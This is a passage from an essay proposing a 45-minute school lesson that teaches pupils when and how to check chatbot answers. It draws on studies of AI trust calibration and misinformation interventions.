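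The best argument for using an absurd example is that nobody needs expertise to see the mistake. Any teacher can show "Sopth" written across Egypt and be confident that the whole class will understand. By contrast, the hotel review practice needed guidelines for spotting fake reviews and explanations that the researchers had corrected by hand.

### Objections to the alternatives

People often need subject knowledge to spot subtle errors, and the experiments support this objection. The students who debated reasoning questions with a chatbot had answered only 49% of the original two-option questions correctly. On the final question, their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. In the hotel review study, the most accurate quarter of participants thought the AI had got 6.9 reviews in ten right, while the least accurate quarter thought 4.7. The AI had actually got eight in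 ten right, so the least accurate participants, who most needed its help, underrated it most.

Lateral reading reduces the need for subject knowledge but doesn't remove it. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg, 2025) cites research in which people without enough background knowledge searched for evidence and ended up relying on poor sources. Teachers can avoid part of the problem by choosing errors that pupils have the means to catch, such as the claim about Brazil, which they can check with one division.

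Checking also takes time. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. An extra minute is little for a question about medicine but a lot for a question about which film to watch. Pupils probably won't check everything even if a lesson tells them to, so the lesson needs to cover when to skip a check.

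The hardest objection to answer is that people may lose the habit of checking when they rarely find errors. Nygren and colleagues compared students at a Swedish school who had played *Bad News*, attended a fact-checking workshop or done neither. Each activity took about half an hour and was followed by a class discussion. Three months later, neither activity had significantly improved the students' ability to judge news, and workshop students did not report using digital checking tools more often. The matched sample had 459 students, fewer than half the number planned, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

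This shows that one short lesson may not create a lasting habit, but neither this study nor the German trial varied how often checking uncovered a mistake. The Berlin experiments come closer to testing this, but their runs of correct diagnoses were too short to settle the question for chatbots.

### A proposed 45-minute lesson

The lesson proposed here is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It still opens with the absurd example but spends most of the time on answers that pupils can't judge at a glance.

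| Minutes | Activity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Show an absurd error, with the tool's name, the date and the number of attempts it took to get | Gets attention and shows that the tool can fail, without hiding the search for a failure |
| 5 to 10 | Show the same tool succeeding at something most of the class would find hard | Makes it harder to conclude that the tool is bad at everything |
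| 10 to 26 | Pupils judge six answers, four right and two subtly wrong, then check them against independent sources | Practises discrimination and lateral reading |
| 26 to 34 | Pupils decide whether they would check the same tool's answers for several different uses | Links checking to the stakes |
| 34 to 45 | Pupils test the current version of the tool and record the results with the date | Shows how to update a belief about AI |

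The success needs to come from the same tool as the failure. If an image generator produced the map, a chatbot's solution to a hard maths problem would not be evidence of what the generator can do. The subtle errors come straight after the success because the success also carries a risk. The chatbot that had been right four times went on to persuade 96% of students of a false answer.

The teacher should use saved text for the six answers so that everyone sees the same thing. One wrong answer could contradict itself, like the claim about Brazil, and the other could cite a study that doesn't exist. Pupils first write "accept", "reject" or "check" beside each answer, so that they commit to a judgment before discussing it. They then have about ten minutes to look things up in pairs. The teacher should explain that the mix was chosen deliberately and that two wrong answers in six is not the tool's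 error rate. Without that explanation, the exercise could exaggerate how often the tool fails, as the hotel review practice may have done.

The scoring should give equal credit for catching a wrong answer and for keeping a right one. With two wrong answers and four right ones, a pupil who rejects everything would get two out of six, and one who accepts everything would get four. A class that catches most of the errors but also rejects many right answers has learned to be suspicious, and the teacher can point this out while the examples are still on the screen.

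The stakes question could compare a chatbot's answers on how long to cook pasta and how much of a medicine to give a small child. Pupils estimate how much harm a mistake would do, how long a check would take and whether the check would catch the mistake. They can taste the pasta, but they should check the dose with the package leaflet or a pharmacist, however accurate the chatbot has been in the past.

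In the retest, pupils give the current tool the prompt that produced the absurd example, along with a set of ordinary questions whose answers they can verify. They record the error if the tool repeats it. If the tool gets everything right, the lesson still works, because the class has seen for itself that the old example is out of date. With 12 pairs checking two answers each, even a perfect result would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 12%, so pupils should not conclude that the tool no longer makes mistakes.

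A follow-up a month later could take ten minutes. Its purpose would be to reinforce checking, so it should leave out the absurd example and use six new answers from the latest version of the tool. In some classes all six should be right. Pupils who have learned to check will confirm them, but those who learned only that AI is unreliable will reject some.
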